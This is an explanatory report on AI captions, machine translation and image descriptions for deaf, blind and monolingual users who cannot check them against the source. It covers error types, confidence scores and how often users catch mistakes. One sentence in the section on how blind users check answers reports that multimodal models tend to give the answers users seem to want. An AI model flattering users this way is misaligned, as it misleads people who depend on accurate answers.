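# Designing AI captions, translations and image descriptions for users who cannot check them against the source

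## Who cannot check the output, and why that changes the design

Automatic captions, machine translation and AI image descriptions turn something a person cannot hear, read or see into text or speech that they can understand. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people read captions produced by automatic speech recognition (ASR), which is software that turns speech into text. Machine translation puts a foreign-language text into a language the reader knows. Blind people use multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, to get a description of a photograph or ask about a detail in it. The original speech, text or image is the *source*, and the people who depend on the output cannot check it against the source. Morris (2019), in *AI and Accessibility*, observed that many people with disabilities must rely on AI "without the ability to verify the output". Someone who knows only one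 language is in the same position with a translated letter.

AI captions, translations and image descriptions are all in everyday use. Over the past decade, automatic speech recognition has increasingly displaced the stenographers and re-speakers who used to caption live US television, according to *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026). Machine translation now runs in earbuds and smart glasses (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, 2026). Seeing AI and Be My AI, two phone apps that describe photographs to blind people, use multimodal models.

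In an example from *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017), a speaker talks about sending information to the lead recruiter for each of several teams, but in the caption it goes to "relief worker for each of those chains".

In the translation example, a human translator rendered a piece of Turkish advice as "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *It's not a Non-Issue* that the best system in a 2018 translation competition dropped the "don't" and produced "you're a candidate for state duty". In a hospital letter, the same error would turn "do not take this drug" into an instruction to take it. Current models rarely make this error. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) report that six open models preserve negation almost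 perfectly. Fewer sentences are therefore wrong, but a reader who cannot check the source still cannot tell which ones.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), blind participants photographed things at home and asked a multimodal model questions. The subtle errors in its answers included wrong medication doses, such as when it confused 100 mg with 200 mg.

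### Three kinds of error, and why they read well

A *substitution* replaces part of the source with something wrong, such as "chains" for "teams" or 100 mg for 200 mg. An *omission* leaves out part of the source, and a *fabrication* adds something the source doesn't contain.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) lists translation errors in hospital discharge instructions that could harm a patient. One error substituted "test tube" for a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose). Another omitted an instruction. The source told patients to take their rescue medication if they did not feel good, but the translation stopped after the part about not feeling good.

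Fabrication has attracted most attention in speech recognition, where it is called "hallucination". Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, examined phrases that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had put into transcripts although nobody had spoken them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) addresses the clearest case, a recording with no speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so any word Whisper produces is fabricated.

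An image description always leaves out most of the picture, so an omission is an error only if the missing detail mattered. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for grading AI answers to blind users, therefore has a category for answers that omit critical information visible in the image. It also has categories for conclusions that go beyond the visible evidence without expressing doubt, and for definite answers about blurry pictures.

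The type of error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Dropping a word usually changes nothing if the word is "the", but reverses the meaning if it is "not". A system can also add a negation that the source did not contain. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) describes Arabic messages in which a particle that normally means "no" serves as emphasis. The system translated the particle literally, so a message from someone who really wanted to commit suicide said, in fluent English, that the writer really did not want to.

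Most of the problem is that the output is fluent. Kafle and Huenerfauth compare the caption about relief workers with a second faulty caption. Each gets five of the twenty spoken words wrong, but the second only drops small words, so that it reads "send it off the lead recruiter for each those teams". A reader can see that something is missing and can probably fill it in. The "relief worker" caption also lacks an article, but nothing in it suggests that "chains" is the wrong word.

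A generative model writes one piece of text at a time, and each new piece depends on both the source and what the model has already written. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) says that generating text this way amplifies Whisper's tendency to produce plausible but incorrect output. When the source is unclear, as with a mumbled word or a smudged label, the model still draws on its knowledge of what text usually looks like, so the sentence still comes out well formed. Fluency is therefore good evidence that the model commands the language but weak evidence that it got the source right. Users can easily mistake fluency for accuracy. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that people may take length, specific detail and a human-like style as signs that an answer is trustworthy, so a specific dose such as "200 mg" may seem reliable even when it is wrong.

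Caption readers do not know what the speaker meant to say, as Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, so they have to detect and repair errors using the surrounding words. That works when the error clashes with its context. Thompson and colleagues give the example of "flower" captioned as "flour", which most readers would repair in a gardening programme but would have no reason to question in a baking programme. A fabrication that fits its context gives readers no such clue. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, told the Associated Press, in an investigation republished by Fortune (2024), that Deaf readers cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". Background knowledge sometimes helps. One blind participant in *More Than Just Access*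 (2026) caught a wrong measurement through knowledge of the field, with no warning from the system.

### Who can see what

"Cannot check" covers several different situations, and they leave the designer with different options.

| Person | The source | The output | Who could compare the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption reader | Cannot hear it, or hears only part | Can read it | The speaker, or any hearing person present |
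| Blind user of an image description | Cannot see it | Can hear it | Any sighted person with access to the image |
| Reader of a translation | Cannot read it | Can read it | Only someone who knows both languages |
| Sender of a translation | Wrote it | Cannot read it | Only someone who knows both languages |

The caption reader in a live conversation is the best placed of the four to check the output, because the speaker is in the room and knows what was said. The reader can ask the speaker to repeat something, and a speaker who can see the captions can correct them without being asked. Television viewers cannot ask a newsreader to repeat anything. A blind user can ask almost any sighted person to look at an image, in the room or over a video link. Asking takes time and effort, and it reduces the user's privacy because the helper also sees the medicine or the bank letter.

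Checking a translation requires knowing what the source says and being able to read the output. The sender knows what the message should mean but cannot read the translation, while the reader can judge only whether the translation makes sense. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) documents errors that show both limits in the Google Translate of that time. The text in a Farsi worksheet ran left to right, which made it illegible to the first Farsi speaker who looked at it. A doctor who knows no Farsi could have handed that sheet to a patient without noticing. In a Chinese translation, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean", so the patient would have read that the day's soybean level was too high. A Chinese reader can tell that this is odd but cannot work out the name of the drug from it. A lost "not" is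 worse than either error, because the sender cannot see it and the sentence still seems normal to the reader.

An aid for one of these people may therefore be useless to the other. The sender can reword the original and try again, or have the output translated back into the original language (*back-translation*) and compare the two versions. The reader can do neither and needs a warning, or a way to reach the sender. Spoken interpretation gives the sender one more chance to catch an error. The app in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* showed a transcript of each speaker's words, so an English speaker could see that "little one" had turned into "Italy won". The transcript let speakers spot errors in speech recognition, but not in the translation itself. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act addresses this gap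 by requiring a third person to review a machine translation of a medical document when accuracy is essential, as Martos and colleagues explain.

Giving users the source does not by itself let them check the output, and neither does an explanation they cannot perceive. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) mentions heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. A blind user who doubts the answer cannot use a heatmap to check it, because the heatmap is also an image. The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) keeps the original PDF next to its answers about technical documents, but its developers concede that going back to the PDF may not be a practical check for a blind reader.

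### Confidence, thresholds and reliance

Users who cannot find the errors themselves need some other signal that an output may be wrong. That signal is usually based on a *confidence score*, the system's numerical estimate of how likely an output, or a single word in it, is to be right. In a made-up example, an app reads the dose on 100 medicine labels and gives each answer one of three scores.

| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
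|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

*Calibration* is how closely the scores match the actual share of correct answers. This app is perfectly calibrated because exactly 90% of the answers with a score of 0.90 are right, and the other two rows match as well. If only 20 of those 30 answers were right, the app would be overconfident.

A *threshold* is the score below which the app flags an answer. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.8, and the app flags 20 answers, 8 of which are wrong. The *precision* of the flags, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Their *recall*, the share of wrong answers that get flagged, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 catches 11 of the 12 errors, for a recall of 92%, but the app now flags half of all answers and precision falls to 22%. With a given set of scores, the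 designer has to trade precision against recall.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful flags. An app that gave all 100 answers a score of 0.88 would also be perfectly calibrated, since 88 of them are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An app whose scores were all 0.2 too low would mislead anyone who heard the numbers, but it would flag the same answers as an app with correct scores if the designer lowered the threshold by 0.2.

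The designer ultimately wants *appropriate reliance*, which means that the user accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. Suppose a user rejects every answer flagged at the 0.8 threshold and accepts the rest. Out of 100 answers, this user accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and rejects 8 wrong ones and 12 right ones, which makes 84 good decisions. A user who ignores the flags and accepts everything makes 88 good decisions, so by a simple count the flags made things worse.

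Whether they really did depends on how much harm each mistake does. Write W for the harm from acting on a wrong answer, R for the harm from rejecting a right one, and p for a calibrated score. Rejecting the answer is better when (1 − p) × W is greater than p × R. For the answers at 0.60, that means W must be more than one and a half times R, and for the answers at 0.90, more than nine times. A wrong dose is plausibly harmful enough to justify rejection at both scores, while the wrong colour for a shirt may not be at either. Morris made the same point about thresholds in general, arguing that the confidence that suffices to label a picture for a sighted person's image search may be far too low to label a street scene for a blind pedestrian.

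False alarms and missed errors both do more harm when the user cannot check the output. A sighted person can dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the label, and may still happen to notice an error that was not flagged. A blind person alone at home who gets a false alarm has to go without the answer or call someone, and has no way to notice an unflagged error. W and R are therefore both higher. A false-alarm rate that sighted users would tolerate can make the same feature not worth having for blind users, and even a respectable recall leaves errors that nothing else will catch.

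### Three families of response

Designers can use a signal of doubt in three ways. The first is to *state confidence* in the output as a whole, as a number or in words, such as a note that the dose may be wrong. The stated confidence must be well calibrated, because the user takes it more or less at face value. It also has to mean something to the user. Morris called it an open challenge to turn a mathematical confidence value into information a person can act on.

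They can also *mark the doubtful parts*, usually called uncertainty markup, with cues such as grey or underlined words in a caption or a change of voice in a spoken description. Precision and recall matter most here, because marking one word draws attention to it and may imply that the others are correct. Markup works best for substitutions. It can also flag a fabrication if the confidence scores happen to be low there. An omission leaves no word to mark, so a caption that has dropped "not" can have a high score on every word it shows.

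Users can also *fall back* on an alternative, such as a new photograph, a repetition by the speaker, an interpreter or a sighted helper. Often the system must first withhold its own answer, which is called abstention. How useful a fallback is depends on who is available. In a meeting, the user can ask the speaker to repeat what they said. A patient reading translated discharge instructions at home late at night may have neither the clinician nor anyone bilingual to ask. With no one to ask, a patient who sees a sentence marked as doubtful knows that something may be wrong but cannot find out what.

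## Measuring the errors and what users catch unaided

A designer needs two numbers for each task before choosing between a stated confidence, marked words and a fallback. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong in real use. The *catch rate* is the share of those wrong outputs that users notice with no help from the system. Together they give the share of all outputs that are wrong but that users accept. If an app gets 20% of its answers wrong and users catch half of those, 10% of all its answers are errors that users accept.

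A benchmark measures the error rate only on its own material. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misfitting With AI* that computer vision systems praised for their accuracy do far worse when blind people use them. A benchmark also doesn't measure how many errors users catch, because nobody has to rely on the answers.

### Answers about photographs

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted errors in daily use. For two weeks between October and December 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used VisionPal, an app the researchers modelled on Seeing AI. Participants took a photo, heard a one-sentence description, could ask follow-up questions, and then rated their trust and satisfaction. The answers came from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers checked the answers to 549 of these questions against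 the photos, leaving out those that the photo could not settle, for example because it was too blurry.

| What the app did | All 549 questions | The 156 about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, at least in part, with nothing false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Gave an answer that was partly or wholly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Abstained | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

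These percentages are shares of all questions, including those the app didn't answer. The error rate among answers alone is higher, and it is the figure that someone who has just heard an answer wants to know. Of the app's 468 answers, 122 (26%) were at least partly wrong, as were 54 of the 118 answers about text and graphics (46%). The researchers call these errors hallucinations, a term they use for anything the image does not support, including misread digits as well as invented objects. Many of the errors were in numbers, such as cooking times, temperatures and medicine doses.

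The app's first descriptions were much better, with about 92% containing no errors. A likely reason is that a single sentence about the most obvious thing in a photo makes few claims, whereas a follow-up question usually asks for a detail that is small or hard to read. Accuracy at describing scenes is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at reading labels, so designers have to measure the two separately.

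Participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries got one of the two lowest ratings, typically after the participant had acted on a wrong answer or asked a sighted person. In one case the app reported no visible blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend standing nearby saw some. The researchers did not ask participants to point out errors, so the study did not measure what share of errors they caught, and a participant could notice an error and still give a 3. Still, the gap between 122 wrong answers and 26 low ratings suggests that participants missed many of the errors.

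All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had asked them not to make critical decisions based only on the AI's output. The bigger limitation now is that GPT-4o is several generations old, so the 22.2% figure applies to late 2024 and is not an estimate for a current app.

In a newer study, *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), eleven blind people used Be My AI for ten days and submitted 363 interactions. In most of these the participant typed or dictated a short follow-up, and participants considered 83% of that group successful. Because the users judged success themselves, a wrong answer that nobody noticed counts as a success, so comparing this figure with the diary study's can't show that the error rate has fallen. The researchers saw a few participants accept wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. Another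 participant heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and rejected the answer because the salad couldn't be that old, but the same check would have missed a date that was wrong by only a week.

### How blind users look for errors

In autumn 2023, Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check such apps. Many first tested an app on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell. People learn from such tests what kinds of mistakes an app makes, but not whether its next answer is right.

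People use touch and sound to check descriptions of objects within reach. One participant could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another heard a package described as possibly an ice pop, felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. These checks work only if the possible objects feel or sound different, so shaking a can of cola won't show whether it is diet.

Users catch errors in text by noticing what doesn't make sense. When an app reads a web address as ending in "dot corn", a practised user understands "dot com". But an app also read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st when the date meant was January 10th, and October 1st doesn't sound wrong. Participants in *More Than Just Access* found such errors easiest to catch when they already knew the content, but people who already know the content need the app least.

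People also check whether several answers agree. One of the six people interviewed in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the app if it says "bottle" three times. How much this helps depends on why the app fails. Suppose it misreads a label in 20% of photos. If glare or a bad angle causes each failure separately, three failures in a row happen only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the app confuses two products because their packaging looks alike, all three photos may well give the same wrong name and make the user more confident in it.

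Trying a second app has a similar weakness. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues mention that Seeing AI and Be My AI both drew on models like GPT-4V, so the two apps may make the same errors. A barcode is a better check because the product name comes from a database. Another of the six participants scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description matches. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed rescan letters with an old portable scanner.

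Asking the model again is easy but does little to show whether its first answer was right. A participant in the interviews by Sakib and colleagues liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. The second answer may be better, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that multimodal models tend to give the answers users seem to want, so the user cannot tell which answer to trust.

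Many of the people in these interviews use the AI for soft drinks and emails, but ask a sighted person about medicine, money or important documents, where a mistake would matter. This is sensible, but it requires them to know beforehand which answers will matter.

Sakib and colleagues also found that participants often blame themselves for errors. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said, explaining that the app could not identify an object without good lighting and the right distance. Bad photos do sometimes cause errors, but a user who cannot see the photo cannot tell whether it or the model was at fault. Someone who assumes it was the photo will take another one instead of doubting the model. Complaints will therefore undercount the system's errors, because users blame their own photography for some of the errors they notice.

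### How many errors the checks find

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured how often users catch errors. They sent a phone and 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The products included pairs that are hard to tell apart by hand, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. A participant picked a product at random, photographed it and heard a label from an app. If the app's confidence was too low, it said "Don't know", and the participant tried again until it gave a label. The participant then judged whether the label was right and said how certain they were. Everyone went through the 15 products twice, for 30 trials each. All of the errors were the app's own rather than planted by the researchers.

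The app was right 76% of the time, and participants caught an average of 49% of its errors. In 30 trials, the average participant accepted 3.7 wrong labels (about one trial in eight) and rejected 0.8 correct ones, so most of their mistakes came from trusting the app too much.

Their certainty was no help. When participants accepted a correct label, they were certain or very certain in 90% of trials. When they accepted a wrong one, the figure was still 84%. Eight of the 12 disagreed that finding errors was difficult. A designer who asks users whether they can spot the mistakes will therefore get a reassuring answer, and it will be wrong. (Earlier research had already found blind people trusting image captions that were not just wrong but nonsensical.)

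Practice didn't help either, at least over one session. Participants caught 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain, and they decided faster the second time. One participant noticed a mistake only when a second can of the same brand was also described as "apricot", since one of the two had to be mango.

The 49% is a rough figure, averaged over 12 people who differed widely. The app was an older image classifier that could name only these 15 products, and participants had heard the list beforehand. That should have made errors easier to catch than in a shop, where the label could be anything. Hong and Kacorri expect the long descriptions from newer models to be harder to check than a product name. The app's accuracy is out of date, but the catch rate is probably less so, because touch and memory work as they did in 2024.

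### Errors in translations

A reader who doesn't know the source language has even less information for judging a translation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, the visitor saw a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place described, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether the choice was right.

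The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and those in the two middle rounds contained an error. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error.

- One group saw clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture. A sentence about looking at a string instrument in a display case became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase."
- Another group saw a change of meaning that did not affect the choice of picture.
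- The last group saw a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. The Spanish speaker had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, which were on the floor by a lift, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages." The wrong picture showed sticky notes on which people had written.

Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed all three kinds of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but neither change of meaning. Those with no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation reliably lower than the correct ones. This included the clumsy translations, which native English speakers had spotted from the English alone when the researchers checked their material. The result for visitors with no Spanish deserves little weight, because there were only 63 of them, or about 21 for each kind of error.

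In the researchers' statistical model, a translation error that pointed to the wrong picture cut the odds of a right choice to about a ninth. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish were unaffected, but those with no Spanish chose wrongly far more often, and knowing a little Spanish gave no protection. Visitors in these less proficient groups were no less confident when they chose wrongly.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that visitors who did not know Spanish followed bad translations because they had no strategy for judging them and did not know what else to do, rather than out of blind faith. These visitors were less confident in their choices than the fluent ones. After losing points to a misleading translation, visitors more often reported comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who could not read the Spanish. The task may have added to the effect, since visitors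 had to choose one of two pictures and could not ask anyone for help. A traveller who could ask a bilingual hotel clerk might behave differently.

The visitors' willingness to use the translator again was lowest after clumsy English (2.81 out of 5), slightly higher after misleading errors (2.90) and highest after changes of meaning that did them no harm (3.00). These differences are small, but visitors knew about the misleading errors only because the task told them they had chosen wrongly. Readers of a real translation seldom get that feedback, so awkward wording may put them off a translator while a fluent change of meaning does not.

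The researchers constructed the errors, so the study doesn't measure how often translators make them. A designer has to measure that rate for each language pair and type of text.

### Errors in captions

The usual measure for captions is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In June 2023, Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, tested eleven services on three-minute samples of university lectures. For native English speakers, the rate ranged from 2.9% for Whisper to 20.1% for Google. The lecturers spoke about 148 words a minute, so a student would have seen about four errors a minute with Whisper and thirty with Google.

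Error rates varied by speaker as well as by service. Averaged over all the services, the rate was 7.0% for native English speakers and 10.2% for people speaking English as a second language. Rates for individual English recordings ranged from 0% to 53.8%. The rate was also higher for live use than for recorded use, at 10.9% against 9.4%. A live system has to output each word before receiving much of what follows, while a system working from a file can use the whole sentence.

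In the newest comparison, *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictated messages to eleven systems in October and November 2026. In a quiet room, with default settings, error rates ranged from 6.9% for Gemini to 13.6% for Deepgram and Qwen. Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error, which Kuhn and colleagues did not, and took most of their English results from one person reading aloud, so these figures are not evidence that speech recognition has got worse since 2023.

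Two systems can score the same on clear speech even though one misses far more words when the speaker whispers. Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost identical error rates in the quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference was missing words, and a caption reader cannot see that words are missing. Recordings of 107 other people whispering showed a similar split, with four systems losing between 7% and 31% of the words and six losing under 2%. Few people whisper in meetings, so the 34.7% rate does not predict how many errors meeting captions will usually contain.

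A language setting can cause the same problem. Mansoor and colleagues also tested the systems on recordings that switch between two languages. When only English was selected, three systems (Gemini, Deepgram and a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves) dropped whatever was said in the other language 86–99% of the time. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33–46%. A Deaf person at a bilingual meeting could miss most of what was said in one language because only the other was selected.

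None of this measures how many errors caption readers catch. Viewer ratings do not either, because viewers cannot mark down errors they haven't noticed. In the survey by Thompson and colleagues, 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated automatic captions about as highly as the captions broadcast on television. Word error rate and two more elaborate measures tracked the ratings fairly well for the broadcast captions but much less well for the automatic ones, possibly because errors in automatic captions often read smoothly. A designer cannot infer from a low word error rate that readers are following, or from a good rating that the captions are right. Designers could measure how many errors readers catch by showing people captions with known errors and asking them to mark the words they think are wrong.

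### Invented passages

Word error rate is particularly bad at revealing fabrication, because a few invented sentences barely change the average over an hour of speech. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Koenecke and colleagues found invented content in about 1% of Whisper transcriptions, and roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented content was more common in recordings with long pauses.

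Speech recognisers invent text far more often when a recording contains no speech. The same paper cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different set of sounds. These results differ too much for either to serve as the rate for a particular meeting room. Newer recognisers also write text for noise-only files. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of files, and FunASR for 29.3%.

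Whisper's behaviour still matters because many products depend on it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the default open model four years after its release. It also notes that developers train other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its tendency to hallucinate.

Developers can reduce the number of invented words. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity, which cut their 86.9% rate to 27.3% but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. Developers can also put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser to discard audio that seems to contain no speech, but captions may then miss words that were spoken. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind such a detector, its error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4% because the detector mistook speech for silence and discarded it. Any test of captions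 should therefore include both silence and faint speech.

### Ranking the tasks

A designer can use these measurements to decide where users most need help. The designer should list tasks as users would describe them, because "reading text" covers both a birthday card and a prescription. For each task, the list should include the error rate, an estimate of the harm from an uncaught error, and the checks the user still has.

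| Task | Harm if an error passes | Error rate to start from | Checks the user still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind person reads a dose from a label | High | 46% of answers about text and graphics in late 2024; measure again with the current model | A sighted person or a pharmacist |
| Blind person identifies a grocery product | Low, unless there is an allergy | 24% in the home study, with an older classifier | Touch, sound, barcode |
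| Deaf student follows a live lecture | Medium | 3–20% of words on recorded lectures in 2023, somewhat more when live | Context, slides, asking the lecturer |
| Patient reads translated discharge instructions at home | High | Measure for the language pair and type of text | Whether the text makes sense; a call to the clinic |

The published rates are placeholders until the designer collects material from real users, such as their own photographs or audio from their meetings, and has someone with access to the source check every output against it. Small samples are misleading for rare errors. If 100 dose readings contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and it takes roughly 300 correct readings in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

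To measure the catch rate, the designer has users judge the same outputs without the source, using their normal checks, and counts the wrong outputs they accept and the right ones they reject. If the system makes few errors, the designer may need to plant some, and these should resemble the system's real errors. Planting errors that are easy to spot, such as "dot corn", would inflate the catch rate.

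Suppose the new measurements show that the app misreads 5% of doses and users catch a fifth of those errors, while it mislabels 20% of grocery products and users catch four-fifths. In both tasks, users accept 4 wrong answers in every 100. Ranking the tasks by accuracy alone would put groceries first, with four times as many errors, but ranking them by the harm from uncaught errors puts doses first, because a wrong dose is more harmful than a wrong grocery label. Users also have the fewest ways to check doses.

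## Getting a signal of doubt from the system

Once designers know where uncaught errors do the most harm, they need a way for the app to pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong. There are five common signals for this. Many apps send the audio, text or photo to another company's model, which limits their choice of signals because they receive only what that company returns.

| Signal | What the designer needs | Available through an interface? |
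|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probabilities the model computed while writing | Only if the provider returns them |
| Separate confidence model | The recogniser's internal activity, plus recordings with known errors | Only if the provider runs one |
| Quality estimation | The source text and its translation | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A model that can answer a question about its own output | Yes |
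| Disagreement between repeated answers | Several runs on the same source | Yes, at several times the cost |

### Word probabilities and confidence models

A speech recogniser writes a caption in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the network's last layer (the softmax) gives every possible token a probability, and the probability of the chosen token is the simplest confidence score. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, multiplying them gives the word a score of 0.72.

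According to AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*, its confidence scores combine probabilities from an acoustic model, based on the sound, and a language model, based on what people usually say. A wrong word that fits its sentence can therefore get a high score even if the sound was unclear.

These probabilities are usually too high. A developer can correct them with temperature scaling, which makes them less extreme by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This improves calibration but does little to separate right words from wrong ones, because it lowers the scores of both.

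A separate confidence model is a second network that takes in the recogniser's internal activity and predicts whether each word is right. It learns to do this from transcripts with known errors. Researchers have also trained such networks to predict where a word is missing, which word probabilities can't show. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) reviewed these techniques in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* and found that none had proved superior. They also note that confidence scores seem to become less reliable as transcripts get worse, which is when users most need them.

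Some transcription models return no usable confidence score. OpenAI returns token probabilities for three of its transcription models but not for the one that labels speakers, so a designer who wants to show who is talking can't get them. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* explains how to request a score for every word. With Google's Chirp 3 model, however, the number returned "isn't truly a confidence score", according to a copy of the documentation titled *chirp 3*. An app could present that number as a confidence score without anyone noticing the mistake.

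### How many caption errors the scores find

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognition services. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold and checked the flags against a correct transcript.

| Service | Word error rate | Average score | Average threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
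| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Roughly half of the flags were false alarms, and roughly half of the wrong words were not flagged. The scores of right and wrong words overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

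Even these figures are a best case, because the researchers chose the threshold separately for each transcript, after the fact, to get the best balance of precision and recall. A live app has to set its threshold in advance, without knowing which words are wrong. For Whisper, the best threshold averaged 0.70 but varied a lot between recordings (standard deviation 0.22).

The recall figures also leave out 7,489 words that the services omitted, because omitted words have no score. Given the services' average word error rate of 11%, omissions were probably a little under a fifth of all errors. If the same share holds for Whisper, its flags caught about 44% of all errors rather than 54%.

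Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* describes its confidence score as a calibrated probability. Deepgram's flags had the highest precision of the nine, but 45% of them were still false. The company may have improved its model since, but calibration alone wouldn't fix the false flags.

The scores were more useful for judging a whole recording. For every service, recordings with a lower average score tended to have more errors. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.88 for IBM and 0.84 for Deepgram, but only 0.42 for AssemblyAI. An app that uses IBM or Deepgram can therefore warn more reliably that the captions are going badly overall than that a particular word is wrong.

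Kuhn and colleagues then tested whether flags help people correct a transcript. They asked 36 hearing native speakers of German to correct three Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio once. Each person corrected one transcript with no flags, one with a wavy red underline on about 4% of the words, and one with a much higher threshold that underlined 13–21%.

Participants removed 47% of the errors when they saw no flags, 48% with sparse flags and 45% with dense flags, differences well within chance. They did respond to the sparse flags, since their odds of changing a word were 2.6 times as high if it was flagged. Because they didn't remove more errors overall, the flags probably shifted their attention from some errors to others. Ten of the 16 people who commented on the flags found them irritating.

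Live correction leaves little time to think, so flags might help more when people have more time to edit. But these participants could hear the speaker and use the sound to decide whether a flagged word was wrong, while a Deaf reader would have only the flag to go on.

### What happens when errors become rarer

Suppose the captions for a three-minute talk contain 470 words, 30 of them wrong. With Whisper's precision of 0.48 and recall of 0.54, the reader would see about 34 flags.

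| | Wrong words | Right words |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 422 |

The reader gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and 14 wrong words look as trustworthy as the 422 right ones.

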